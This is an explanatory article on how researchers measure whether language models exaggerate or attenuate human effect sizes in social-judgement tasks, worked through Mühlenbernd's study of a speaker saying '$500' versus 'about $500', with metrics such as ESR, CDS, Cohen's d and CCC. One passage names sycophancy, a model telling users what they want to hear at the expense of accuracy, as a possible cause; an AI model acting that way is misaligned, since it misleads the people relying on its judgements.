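# Exaggerated and attenuated effect sizes in language models' social judgements

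## Human ratings as a yardstick for model judgements

Large language models can answer the questions that psychologists and pollsters usually put to people, such as how competent a speaker sounds or how much blame someone deserves. Researchers compare the models' answers with people's to learn how closely a model reproduces human social judgement. Often the model gets the direction of a human effect right but its size wrong. The model's effect is called exaggerated if it is larger than the human one and attenuated if it is smaller.

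Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, gave three language models six scenarios and compared their ratings with those of people in an earlier experiment. In one scenario, Jamie's insured bicycle has been stolen, and an insurance agent asks over the phone what it cost. Jamie replies either "The bicycle cost $500" or "The bicycle cost about $500." A reader then rates how competent Jamie sounds, from 1 (not at all competent) to 7 (very competent). The effect is the difference in ratings between the two replies.

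The reader's rating is a graded social judgement, meaning a rating of a social quality on a scale. Each version of the story is a condition. In the human experiment chance decided which version a participant read, so a gap between the average ratings of two conditions should come from the wording and not from the kind of people who happened to read it. There was also a second setting, in which a friend who is casually thinking of buying a bicycle asks Jamie the same question and hears one of the same two answers. Two answers in two settings make four conditions. With invented averages, the arithmetic looks like this:

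| Who asks | "$500" | "about $500" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance agent | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Friend | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |

The raw effect is the difference between two conditions' averages, in scale points. Here precision raises Jamie's rating by 1.4 points with the agent and 0.6 with the friend. The average of the two, 1.0, is the main effect of precision. The interaction effect is the amount by which one factor's effect changes with another, in this case 1.4 minus 0.6, or 0.8. Vagueness therefore lowers Jamie's rating more when the person asking has a form to fill in. The real participants showed the same pattern, rating the precise speaker as more competent, and by a wider margin where the situation called for precision. A model can match one of these effects and miss the other. If it lowered Jamie's rating by one point for "about" no matter who was asking, it would match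 the main effect exactly but show no interaction.

Unlike the answer to a sum, how competent someone sounds depends on how listeners hear them, so the average listener's rating is the obvious standard for a model's judgement. This standard measures only how closely the model resembles people, and a model that matched them perfectly would also match their prejudices.

Human averages are also imprecise, because they come from limited samples. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports correlations between people's scores on different questionnaires, calculated once from 40 people and once from a full panel. The two sets of correlations agreed only at r = 0.809, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Individual ratings also vary around the average. In Mühlenbernd's study, the models' mean ratings were 0.5 to 0.9 points further from individual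 people's ratings than from the human averages.

### Two ways to put a model through the task

The simpler way is to have the model itself rate Jamie. Mühlenbernd gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the instructions from the human experiment, asked for a single number from 1 to 7, ran every query ten times and averaged the results. The basic prompt did not describe a rater for the model to play.

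The other way to get an effect from a model is to have it simulate many participants. A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer a study as a person would, often with a described background, or persona. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which the researcher gives the model characteristics such as age, gender and education, shows it one condition of the experiment, and asks how this type of person would respond. In a more elaborate version, the "digital twin", the researcher supplies one real person's past survey answers or interview transcripts and asks for that person's response. The researcher then averages the simulated answers within each condition and takes the difference between conditions, as with human participants. *Large language models can predict results of social science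 experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports effects obtained this way from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, for an archive of 70 survey experiments on Americans.

Asking a model to rate Jamie directly is a different task from asking it to rate Jamie as a retired teacher would. In the second task, the model can misjudge retired teachers as well as Jamie.

Both methods usually involve asking many times, and the effect of this repetition depends on a setting called temperature. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that for one version of the bicycle story the model gives "4" a probability of 5%, "5" a probability of 70% and "6" a probability of 25%. Before the draw, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales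 the results so that they add up to 1. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, and the ratings average 5.2 over many runs. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "5" approaches 100%, so almost every run returns 5. At temperature 2 the probabilities move closer together, to roughly 14%, 54% and 32%.

So temperature can change the average answer as well as the variety of answers. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) makes this point about simulated surveys and reports that lowering the temperature made predictions of human answers worse under every prompting method tested. The shift in the example is only 0.2 points, but if it happens in only one condition, it changes the measured difference between conditions by the same amount.

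*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words from models, recommends temperature 0 for researchers who can run a query only once, but warns that commercially hosted models may still vary a little. At higher temperatures, it advises repeating the query and averaging the ratings, as one would with human raters. Researchers can also record the model's probabilities directly instead of sampling from them, which gives the 5.2 without repeated queries.

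*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) gives good reason to think that running a model a hundred times is not like asking a hundred people. The study collected ratings of ability from people and from a language model, which it sampled repeatedly at temperature 1. In some conditions, all the model's answers were identical. This can happen because temperature only spreads out probabilities that the model already has. If a model puts 99% on one number, ten runs at temperature 1 will all give the same answer about 90% of the time. Any remaining variation is noise around a single judgement, whereas people differ because they interpret the sentence differently. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) similarly found that repeating a trial added almost nothing to the variation in ratings from three small models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

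Raising the temperature sometimes brings the spread of model answers closer to that of human answers. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) re-ran experiments from operations management, the study of decisions such as how much stock to order. Model answers clustered on a few options while human answers covered a wide range, and a higher temperature narrowed the gap. But in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), three temperature settings produced nearly the same averages and spread. The two findings are compatible because, when each simulated respondent has its own profile, most of the variety may come from the profiles and little from random sampling.

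Some researchers match the number of model runs to the number of human participants. *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, a comparison of human and GPT-4 problem-solving, aimed for 170 participants in each of its first four experiments and the same number of GPT-4 runs, at temperature 0.7. More runs only give a more precise estimate of GPT-4's average response, which can still be a poor estimate of what people think.

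Researchers cannot set the temperature of some newer models. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature setting, so researchers cannot repeat an older study on it at the original temperature.

### Level, difference and spread

A model's answers can differ from human answers in three separate ways. The next table covers only the insurance agent's setting and again uses invented numbers. "Spread" means the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far individual answers lie from their average.

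| | "$500" | "about $500" | Difference | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Model with wrong level | 4.9 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Model with wrong difference | 6.6 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Model with wrong spread | 5.9 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 |

A level error is the gap between the model's average and the human average within one condition. The error in the effect equals the level error in one condition minus the level error in the other. The model with the wrong level rates Jamie one point too low in both conditions, so the errors cancel and the effect of precision comes out right. The model with the wrong difference doubles that effect, because its level errors are 0.7 and −0.7, and 0.7 minus −0.7 gives an excess of 1.4 points. Its overall average is 5.2, the same as the human one, so checking only that figure would not reveal the error.

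The last model gets both averages right, but its answers are less spread out than real people's. This is a serious fault for someone who wants to know how much the public disagrees. It can also inflate measures of effect size that divide the difference between the averages by the spread, because the difference is correct but the spread is too small.

Exaggeration and attenuation are errors in the size of a difference, and a model can make them even when its average ratings and the spread of its ratings match people's. In an early study, *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, ChatGPT's average scores came close to those of the American National Election Study, a long-running survey of US voters. But its answers varied less than real ones, and the regression coefficients, which express how much answers differ between one kind of respondent and another, often differed significantly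 from those in the real data. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. This suggests that a model can exaggerate group differences even when its answers vary too little overall.

Sycophancy and overconfidence, two familiar faults of language models, might explain wrong effect sizes. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Overconfidence means stating or implying more confidence than the model's record of being right would justify. Mühlenbernd calls the models that exaggerate "overconfident", but the study measured only the models' ratings of Jamie and the other speakers, not how confident the models were in those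 ratings. Whether either fault is related to the size of a model's effects needs to be tested.

### Who relies on the sizes

A rough idea of an effect's direction is enough for some purposes. For example, Hullman and colleagues describe researchers who simulate a planned study to catch confusing instructions or choose among several designs, and who then run the study on people.

Some uses of model judgements require an accurate effect size. Stanford University (2025) lists estimating the best sample size among the tasks that social scientists can now give to simulated subjects. By a common rule of thumb, a study comparing two groups needs about 16 divided by d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, where d is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation. If the true d is 0.4, the study needs 100 people per group. If a model doubles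 the effect to 0.8, the rule gives 25 per group, which leaves the study with less than a 30% chance of detecting the true effect. The researcher may well conclude that the idea was wrong. If a model understates the effect, the study may cost more than it needs to, or nobody may run it because the effect looks too small to bother with. Ashokkumar and colleagues, who surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, also assessed pilot testing, choosing between interventions and identifying published effects that need replication. Choosing between interventions with different costs requires knowing how much each one achieves.

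Some companies now ask a model what the public thinks instead of asking the public, a practice known as silicon sampling. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at the Pew Research Center, says in the Center's *Q&A* (2026) on threats to polling that it uses silicon sampling only in experiments and never for its published results. Political campaigns are also a market. For *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed researchers about focus groups made up entirely of simulated voters. Campaigns often want to measure a difference, such as how much better one group responds to a message than another. Errors may also vary by group. The overview of Pew's report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) identifies Republicans and Black adults as groups for whom simulated surveys are especially error-prone.

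Effect sizes also matter to anyone who uses a model to rate actual people, such as job applicants or employees. Mühlenbernd cautions against using automated social judgements in consequential decisions without careful human oversight, and errors in size alone could do damage. For example, a recruiter might give an applicant one extra point for relevant experience and take off half a point for a vague answer. An experienced applicant who answers vaguely would then rank above an inexperienced one who answers precisely. A model that adds the same point for experience but takes off two for vagueness would reverse that ranking, even though it scores both qualities in the same direction as the recruiter.

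## Measuring exaggeration and attenuation

The size of a model's effect means little if the effect has the opposite sign to the human one. When the signs match, the model shows directional agreement. If people rate the precise Jamie as more competent and the model does too, they agree in direction, whether the model's gap is 3 points or 0.01. Mühlenbernd checks main effects and interactions separately. A model agrees on the interaction if its gap is wider with the insurance agent than with the friend, as the human gap is.

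Many researchers also check whether the model's effect is statistically significant, as the human one was. This is a poor measure of effect size, because the researcher decides how many simulated answers to collect, and with enough of them almost any gap becomes significant. The test is also easy to do well on. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, re-analysed the GPT-4 predictions that Ashokkumar and colleagues released. Of the 156 human effects that the original researchers hypothesised, 93 were not significant, so someone who predicted "no effect" every time would match the human result in 60% of cases. GPT-4 matched it in 58% or 71%, depending on how one calculates the uncertainty of its predictions.

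For size, Mühlenbernd introduces the Effect Size Ratio (ESR):

ESR = |model effect| ÷ |human effect|

An ESR of 1 is a perfect match, a higher value is exaggeration and a lower one attenuation. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a model effect of −0.7 against a human effect of 0.7 also gives an ESR of 1. That is why the check on direction has to come first. The Calibration Deviation Score (CDS) is the average distance of the ratios from 1 over n effects:

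CDS = (|ESR₁ − 1| + |ESR₂ − 1| + … + |ESRₙ − 1|) ÷ n

If a model's ratios for three effects are 2.4, 1.1 and 0.6, the distances are 1.4, 0.1 and 0.4, and the CDS is 0.63.

### Raw and standardised effects

ESR compares raw effects, so both must be on the same scale. A gap of 1 point on a scale from 1 to 6 is worth only 0.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, and there is no obvious way to convert rating points into dollars donated. Researchers who compare many studies therefore tend to use the standardised effect, Cohen's d, which is the raw effect divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. But a model's d usually has the model's own standard deviation in the denominator, and that can change the verdict. The numbers here are invented:

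| | "$500" | "about $500" | Raw effect | Standard deviation | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Model A | 6.3 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 4.25 |
| Model B | 5.4 | 5.05 | 0.35 | 0.2 | 1.75 |

Model A exaggerates by either measure, but its ESR is 2.4 while its d is 8.5 times the human d. Model B's raw effect is half the human one, an ESR of 0.5, and yet its d is 3.5 times too large. It attenuates by one measure and exaggerates by the other. The general rule is:

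model d ÷ human d = (model effect ÷ human effect) × (human standard deviation ÷ model standard deviation)

That is 2.43 × 3.5 for Model A and 0.5 × 7 for Model B. So anyone who claims that a model exaggerates has to specify the measure.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) provide a real case in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*. They told six models that they had just hired a candidate, disclosed only the candidate's sex, and had each model fill in a personality questionnaire about the candidate. Claude Opus 4.5, working in Korean, rated women as more emotional than men with a d of 2.04, five times the d of 0.41 for South Koreans describing themselves. Claude's d was this large because its scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.20. The raw gap was 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 5. If Korean people's scores had a standard deviation of, say, 0.5, the human gap would be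 about 0.2 points, and Claude's ESR would be 2 rather than 5.

A small spread cannot create an effect by itself. DeepSeek's scores in English varied as little as Claude's in Korean, but its raw gap was tiny and its d was only 0.18.

The length of the questionnaire also affects d. The emotionality score averages 16 items, and Claude's d in Korean was 2.04 on that score but only 0.44 to 1.03 on single items. Averaging left the gap at 0.41 points but cut the standard deviation from around 0.6 to 0.2, because random variation in the answers largely cancelled out. In people it should cancel less, since an anxious person gives anxious answers to many of the items. A longer questionnaire can therefore widen the distance between a model's d and the human d even when the raw effects stay the same.

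Repeated runs of a model also do not substitute for different people, as *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* points out. A d based on such runs divides the effect by the random variation in one model's answers, while the human d divides it by the variation among people. The prompt can also change the standard deviation used to calculate d. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that the variance of model answers was about 61% lower when the prompt asked for a simulated human than under a neutral prompt. If the raw effect stayed the same, a drop of that size would multiply d by about 1.6.

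Researchers can also put the same simulated persona through both conditions and divide the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents, used this paired version of d when it swapped persona traits such as gender. The paired d ranked the traits differently from the raw average change, because it is high whenever all personas react alike, and would be infinite if every persona moved by exactly 0.1 points.

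A simple way to avoid most of this is to divide both effects by the human standard deviation, as Shao and colleagues do. Model A's effect becomes 1.7 ÷ 1.4, or 1.21, compared with 0.5 for people, so the ratio is 2.4, the same as the ESR.

When a study reports a ratio of two d's, one can still work out how much of it comes from the spread, because the two factors multiply and so their logarithms add. For Model A, spread accounts for 59% of the inflation on a log scale (log 3.5 / log 8.5). Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, put 1,052 Americans through five experiments and then simulated the same people, using Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's 2026 revision. Simulations based only on demographics inflated d by a median factor of 8.2. Simulations based on people's interview and survey answers inflated it less,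 partly because the model estimated the spread of answers better.

### Correlation, concordance and error

When Park and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 each person's interview and survey answers, the simulated effect sizes (d) were still a median of 4.9 times the human effect sizes. However, the simulated and human effects correlated at 0.92 across the five experiments.

The two results are compatible because correlations do not depend on scale, so doubling every effect a model produces would leave them unchanged. Pearson's correlation measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line, and it is perfect for any rising line, whatever the slope. *Ten quick tips for getting the most scientific value* gives the example of temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit, which correlate perfectly although the numbers differ. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it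 captures even less about their size.

Suppose that five human effects are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 points. The table shows how four imaginary models would score on them. CCC is the concordance correlation coefficient and RMSE is the root mean square error.

| Model effects | Rank correlation | CCC | RMSE | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All doubled | 1 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| All halved | 1 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
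| All zero | undefined | 0 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Right sizes, wrong order (0.8, 0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.87 |

The CCC measures how close the pairs lie to the line on which the model's value equals the human value:

CCC = 2 × r × sₘ × sₕ ÷ (sₘ² + sₕ² + (aₘ − aₕ)²)

Here r is Pearson's correlation, sₘ and sₕ are the standard deviations of the model and human values, and aₘ and aₕ are their averages. The CCC is 1 only if the model value equals the human value in every pair. It falls when the model's values are in the wrong order, too spread out or too bunched, or too high or too low on average. But you can't tell from a CCC of 0.42 alone whether the model doubled the effects or halved them.

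The CCC is the product of r and a second factor for scale and level. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reported both factors in *HumanStudy-Bench*, which simulated participants in 12 classic studies. They chose the CCC because Pearson's correlation would be perfect even if a model inflated every effect tenfold. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest CCC, at 0.265. Its second factor was 0.90 but its r was only 0.29, so the effect sizes were about right overall but attached to the wrong findings, as in the last row of the table. Because the human data are noisy, they estimate that even a perfect replication with new people would score only about 0.93.

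The RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between model and human values. It is in the original units, so it is easy to interpret, but it combines errors of order with errors of scale. The jumbled model in the table has a lower RMSE than the one that doubles every effect, even though halving would make the doubled effects perfect and no rescaling would correct the jumbled ones. Doubling every effect also gives the same RMSE as always predicting zero, because when the true effect is 0.7 points, predictions of 1.4 and 0 are both off by 0.7. Shao and colleagues use "always zero" as their baseline for this reason. Across the 156 hypothesised effects, GPT-4's predictions correlated with the human results at 0.81, but their mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of always predicting zero.

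All of these measures can be applied to average ratings instead of effects, as Mühlenbernd does. A model that rates every speaker one point too low then has an RMSE of 1 and a reduced CCC, even if all its effects are right. A model can also have small errors in its average ratings but a large error in its effect. In the earlier table, each of Model A's averages is within 0.7 points of the human one, but its effect is one point too large. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) similarly warn against inferring accurate effects from realistic answers.

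### The slope across many studies

With effects from dozens of studies, one can plot each human effect against the model's effect and fit a straight line. The slope of this line is:

slope = r × (standard deviation of human effects ÷ standard deviation of model effects)

A model that doubles every effect has a slope of 0.5, meaning each additional point of predicted effect corresponds to half a point in people, while a model that halves every effect has a slope of 2. Because the calculation doesn't divide by any single human effect, one study with a tiny effect cannot badly distort the result. The calculation can also include effects that the model produced and people did not, and a large effect of this kind will usually pull the slope towards zero. One way to correct predictions is to multiply them by the slope, which raised GPT-4's improvement over always predicting zero from 10% to 66%.

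However, a slope below 1 can result from unreliable predictions as well as exaggerated ones. If a model's effects vary as much as people's but correlate with them at only 0.5, the slope is also 0.5. The predictions need shrinking either way, so studies should report the correlation alongside the slope to help distinguish the two causes.

The direction of the regression also matters. Liu and colleagues regressed model effects on human effects and described the slope of 0.526 for Claude Haiku 4.5 as a dampening trend. Dividing that slope by the correlation of 0.313 shows that the model's effects were more extreme than people's, varying about 1.7 times as much. The slope was below 1 only because the correlation was so weak.

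A smaller problem is that the sign of an effect often depends on which condition the researcher happens to subtract from the other. Reversing the subtraction for some studies changes the fitted line, unless the line is forced through the origin.

### Where the measures break down

ESR becomes erratic when the human effect is close to zero. In one of Park and colleagues' experiments, the human d was 0.04 and simulations based only on demographics gave 0.23. The ratio is almost 6, although the difference is only 0.19. The same difference would have given a ratio of 1.2 if the human d had been 0.9. The human figure is also uncertain. With about a thousand participants, the true d could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.08 to 0.16, so the true ratio could be 1.4 or 20, or the simulated effect could be in the wrong direction. Park and colleagues report a median ratio, which reduces the influence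 of any one such study. CDS is a mean, so a single small human effect can inflate it. If nine effects match perfectly and the tenth is 0.5 points where people show 0.05, the CDS is 0.9.

CDS also counts exaggeration more heavily than attenuation. Halving an effect adds 0.5 to the sum and doubling it adds 1. Attenuation can add at most 1, when the model shows no effect, but exaggeration can add any amount. The score doesn't distinguish between the two errors, so a CDS of 0.4 could mean that every effect is 40% too large or that every effect is 40% too small.

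Taking the logarithm of the ESR gives equal weight to exaggeration and attenuation by the same factor. The base-2 logarithm is 1 for an ESR of 2 and −1 for an ESR of 0.5. The signed average of these logarithms shows whether the model exaggerates or attenuates effects on average, and the unsigned average shows how large its errors are. A model that doubles half of the effects and halves the rest has a CDS of 0.75, a signed average of 0 and an unsigned average of 1.

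Which version is better depends on the use. If a person's loss grows in proportion to the error in points, doubling the effect is twice as bad as halving it. For choosing a sample size, the log ratio is more natural, because doubling or halving d changes the recommended sample by the same factor of four. However, the log ratio is undefined when the model's effect is exactly zero.

Neither version covers effects that people do not show. Mühlenbernd's experiment tested twelve effects, a main effect and an interaction for each of six attributes, and CDS includes only the ten that were significant in people. People did not rate precise speakers as significantly more likeable overall, so a model could rate them two points more likeable without changing its score. Models often produce such effects. Hullman and colleagues report that in a replication of 156 psychology and management studies, models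 produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A sensible addition to CDS would be to report the model's raw effects wherever the human effect is absent.

Including only significant human effects also makes models look less prone to exaggeration than they are. Suppose the true effect is 0.4 points, the standard deviation is 1.4, and a study has 50 people in each condition. Only estimates above about 0.55 will be significant at the 5% level, so every significant result in the right direction overstates the effect by more than a third. The average significant estimate is about 0.73. Compared with that average, a model with an effect of exactly 0.4 has an ESR of 0.55 and appears to attenuate the effect. The bias shrinks as the evidence for the human effect gets stronger, so it should be small for the nine of Mühlenbernd's ten effects with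 p-values below 0.001. It may be larger for the tenth, an interaction that was significant only at the 5% level.

Apparent matches also need checking. Shao and colleagues count a prediction as matching if the 90% confidence interval for its error lies entirely within 0.20 human standard deviations of zero. By this standard, a human experiment with fewer than about 136 people per condition cannot confirm a match, however good the model, and a margin of 0.10 requires about 540 per condition. When human effects are small, a match is too easy to get, because a prediction of no effect is close enough to pass. Predicting zero every time matched 72 of the 156 human effects. GPT-4 matched 58, including 42 of those 72. Those 42 matches are weak evidence that GPT-4 was responding to the treatments at all.

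Finally, the ends of the rating scale limit how far a model can exaggerate. On a scale from 1 to 7, no effect can exceed 6 points, and the practical limit is usually much lower. In the earlier example, the human averages were 5.6 and 4.9, an effect of 0.7 points. If a model rates the vague Jamie 6.4, it can rate the precise Jamie no higher than 7, so its effect is at most 0.6 and its ESR at most 0.86. This would count as attenuation, though the cause is a level error. Large human effects also leave less room for exaggeration. A model could multiply an effect of 0.2 points by 30, but it could not double an effect of 3.5.

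## A test case: how precise numbers make a speaker sound

In the experiment with Jamie and the stolen bicycle, Mühlenbernd compares three models with people on ten effects, then tries to correct the models' errors by changing the prompt. The human ratings come from *Social meaning and pragmatic reasoning*, by Solt, Mühlenbernd and Burbelko (2025), in the proceedings *Experiments in Linguistic Meaning*. Social meaning is what listeners conclude about a speaker from the speaker's phrasing. The paper reports two matched-guise studies, in which the speaker and situation stay the same and only the wording changes. Mühlenbernd uses the data from the first, which had 371 participants.

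In each of the six scenarios, the speaker gave a precise or approximate number to someone with a high or low need for precision. Participants rated the speaker on six traits, including competence and likeability. Ten of the twelve possible effects were statistically significant (five main effects and five interactions), and Mühlenbernd compares the models' effect sizes with these ten.

### What listeners infer from "about"

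Solt and colleagues explain the human ratings with ideas from pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies what listeners infer beyond the literal meaning of words. When Jamie says "about $500", a listener knows that Jamie could have said "$500" and looks for a reason. Perhaps Jamie doesn't know the price, can't be bothered to recall it, or thinks the other person doesn't need an exact figure. The insurance agent clearly needs one, so ignorance and carelessness are the more likely reasons. With the friend, "about $500" may just be a sensible answer.

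The Rational Speech Act framework, which Mühlenbernd also draws on, expresses this kind of inference as a probability calculation. The listener considers how often each kind of speaker would choose these words and works backwards:

P(doesn't know | "about") = P("about" | doesn't know) × P(doesn't know) ÷ P("about")

Suppose that 20% of bicycle owners don't know what their bicycle cost, and that these owners say "about" before the price 90% of the time. Owners who do know the price say "about" 50% of the time to a friend, but only 10% of the time to an insurance agent. A reader who sees Jamie say "about $500" should infer a 31% chance that Jamie doesn't know the price if the listener is a friend, and a 69% chance if the listener is an agent. If the reader rates a speaker who knows the price 6 for competence and one who doesn't 3, Jamie's average rating after saying "about $500" is 5.1 with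 the friend and 3.9 with the agent. If Jamie leaves out "about", the average is about 5.9 with either listener.

The same calculation suggests how a model could exaggerate an effect. A reader who assumes that nobody who knew the price would say "about" to an insurance agent will be certain that Jamie doesn't know it, and will give a 3 instead of a 3.9. This raises the effect of precision with the agent from 2.0 to 2.9 points, and the interaction from 1.2 to 2.1. So settling on a single explanation too quickly can make an effect too large without changing its direction.

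The human results fit the pragmatic account. Solt and colleagues found that the social meaning of a precise number depended on the context and, to some extent, on what the speaker knew. It also correlated with the reasons participants inferred for the speaker's choice of words. This correlation is weaker evidence than the rest, because someone who already finds Jamie incompetent may therefore infer that Jamie has forgotten the price. Mühlenbernd's talk *Do Large Language Models Approximate Social Meaning?* formalises the account as the Social Evaluation Model, in which listeners judge competence and likeability from what they infer about the speaker's knowledge and motives.

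### The models under the plain prompt

Here, GPT, Claude and Gemini refer to GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each prompt, each model answered 144 questions ten times at temperature 1, giving 1,440 answers per model.

Every model's effects had the same direction as the human ones, under this prompt and all the others. This is more impressive because some of the effects were interactions, which models often fail to reproduce. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites a large replication by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects but only 46% to 63% of interactions. That replication used a stricter standard, because it also required effects to be statistically significant. Mühlenbernd's ten effects are also not independent tests, because they all come from the same replies and someone who sounds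 competent will often sound good in other ways too.

The effect sizes were much less accurate. In the table below, a Calibration Deviation Score (CDS) of 0 is perfect, and the root mean square error (RMSE) measures the error in the average ratings, in scale points.

| Model | CDS, main effects | CDS, interactions | CDS, all ten | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.325 | 0.46 | 0.393 | 0.811 |
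| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.85 | 0.231 | 0.538 | 0.766 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.39 | 1.572 | 1.480 | 1.262 |

Mühlenbernd reports the figures that have three decimals. The other figures can be calculated from these, because five of the ten effects are main effects and five are interactions.

Claude and Gemini exaggerated the main effects. If they exaggerated all five, Claude's effects averaged 1.85 times the human size and Gemini's averaged 2.39 times. Gemini usually exaggerated the interactions as well, and a few of its effects across the four prompts were more than 4.5 times the human size. GPT's main effects were close to human size or attenuated.

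GPT has the best overall score, but its interactions were about twice as far from the human ones as Claude's. Claude exaggerated the effect of vagueness in general, but came closer to people on how much more vagueness matters to an insurance agent than to a friend. GPT's lead on main effects is also smaller than it looks, because CDS penalises exaggeration more than attenuation. If all of GPT's main effects were attenuated, they averaged about two-thirds of the human size and would need to be multiplied by about 1.5 to correct them, while Claude's would need to be divided by 1.85.

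GPT's average ratings were also further from people's than Claude's, with an RMSE of 0.811 against 0.766, although its effect sizes were more accurate. Its errors in the average ratings must therefore have cancelled out between conditions more than Claude's did. Claude was slightly better for estimating how competent Jamie sounds, while GPT was better for estimating how much the word "about" lowers Jamie's ratings.

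### Four prompts

Mühlenbernd then used four prompts to test whether the reasoning that pragmatics attributes to human listeners would bring the models' effects closer to human size.

The plain prompt contains only the human experiment's instructions, the scenario, the question and the scale. The model has to answer with a single number.

For the worked-example prompt, Mühlenbernd inserted an example between the instructions and the scenario. In the example, Jordan asks Sam when a meeting starts, and Sam replies that it starts "at around 9". The question is how polite Sam sounds. A few lines of reasoning then explain that Sam gave an approximate time, which can be appropriate and polite, and that nothing in the reply suggests rudeness. The answer given is 6. Mühlenbernd included the example to make the model aware of alternatives, the other things a speaker could have said.

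The motives prompt has no example, but its question is longer. Before the model rates Jamie, the prompt explains that speakers with different knowledge and motives can use the same words, and instructs the model not to assume a single motive unless the context clearly supports it. Step 1 is to list two or three plausible reasons for the wording. Step 2 is to give "a balanced social evaluation of the speaker" based on this uncertainty. The model must still reply with only a number.

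The combined prompt contains both the worked example and the longer question.

| Prompt | Claude, CDS | Gemini, CDS | GPT, RMSE | Claude, RMSE | Gemini, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.538 | 1.480 | 0.811 | 0.766 | 1.262 |
| Worked example | 0.720 | 2.094 | 0.565 | 0.724 | 1.422 |
| Motives | 0.310 | 0.848 | 0.601 | 0.701 | 1.066 |
| Combined | 0.31 | 1.338 | 0.547 | 0.576 | 1.125 |

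The motives prompt helped the two models that exaggerated, Gemini and Claude. Gemini's CDS fell by more in absolute terms, but the proportional drops were similar, 43% for Gemini and 42% for Claude. Even with the motives prompt, Gemini's effects were further from human size than Claude's or GPT's were under the plain prompt.

The worked example made both Gemini and Claude worse. Gemini's interactions worsened most, with their CDS rising from 1.572 to 2.470. Claude's interactions improved slightly, from 0.231 to 0.205, but its main effects went from 0.85 to about 1.24. Claude's average ratings also moved a little closer to people's, so a researcher who looked only at the RMSE would have concluded that the example had helped. For GPT, the example modestly improved both kinds of effect and greatly improved the average ratings.

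GPT did best with the combined prompt, which lowered its CDS from 0.393 to 0.304. This was also the only prompt that improved every calibration measure for every model. The measures were RMSE, concordance correlation (CCC), and CDS for main effects and for interactions.

Mühlenbernd uses the pragmatic account to interpret these results. Drawing attention to the alternative wording makes the contrast between "$500" and "about $500" more prominent, and a model overreacts to it if it doesn't also reason about why the speaker might have chosen one of them. Reasoning about the speaker's knowledge and motives moderates the response. Only the combined prompt helped all three models on every measure, so Mühlenbernd suggests that human-like inference may need both kinds of reasoning at once, as the Rational Speech Act framework holds.

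### Other explanations for the prompts' effects

The evidence that both kinds of reasoning are necessary is weak. Some of the combined prompt's improvements were tiny. For example, the CDS for Claude's interactions fell from 0.231 to 0.228, which could easily be chance variation between runs. Overall, the combined prompt was no better than the motives prompt for Claude's effect sizes and much worse for Gemini's. For Claude, it did better on main effects (0.395 against about 0.45) but worse on interactions (0.228 against 0.167). Mühlenbernd acknowledges that the combined prompt often did worse on effect sizes and suspects that the worked example interferes with the instructions about motives.

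The motives prompt may also work simply because it asks for a "balanced" evaluation. A model could comply by moving all its ratings towards the middle of the scale, regardless of Jamie's motives, which would shrink every effect. If all ten of Gemini's effects were exaggerated under the plain prompt, they averaged 2.48 times the human size. Shrinking each by a quarter would lower the average to 1.86 and, as long as none fell below human size, the CDS to 0.86, close to the observed 0.848. If a model already attenuates effects, shrinking them would move them further from the human sizes, which may be why the motives prompt did not improve every measure for every model. A prompt that asked for a balanced rating without mentioning knowledge or motives would help to separate the two explanations.

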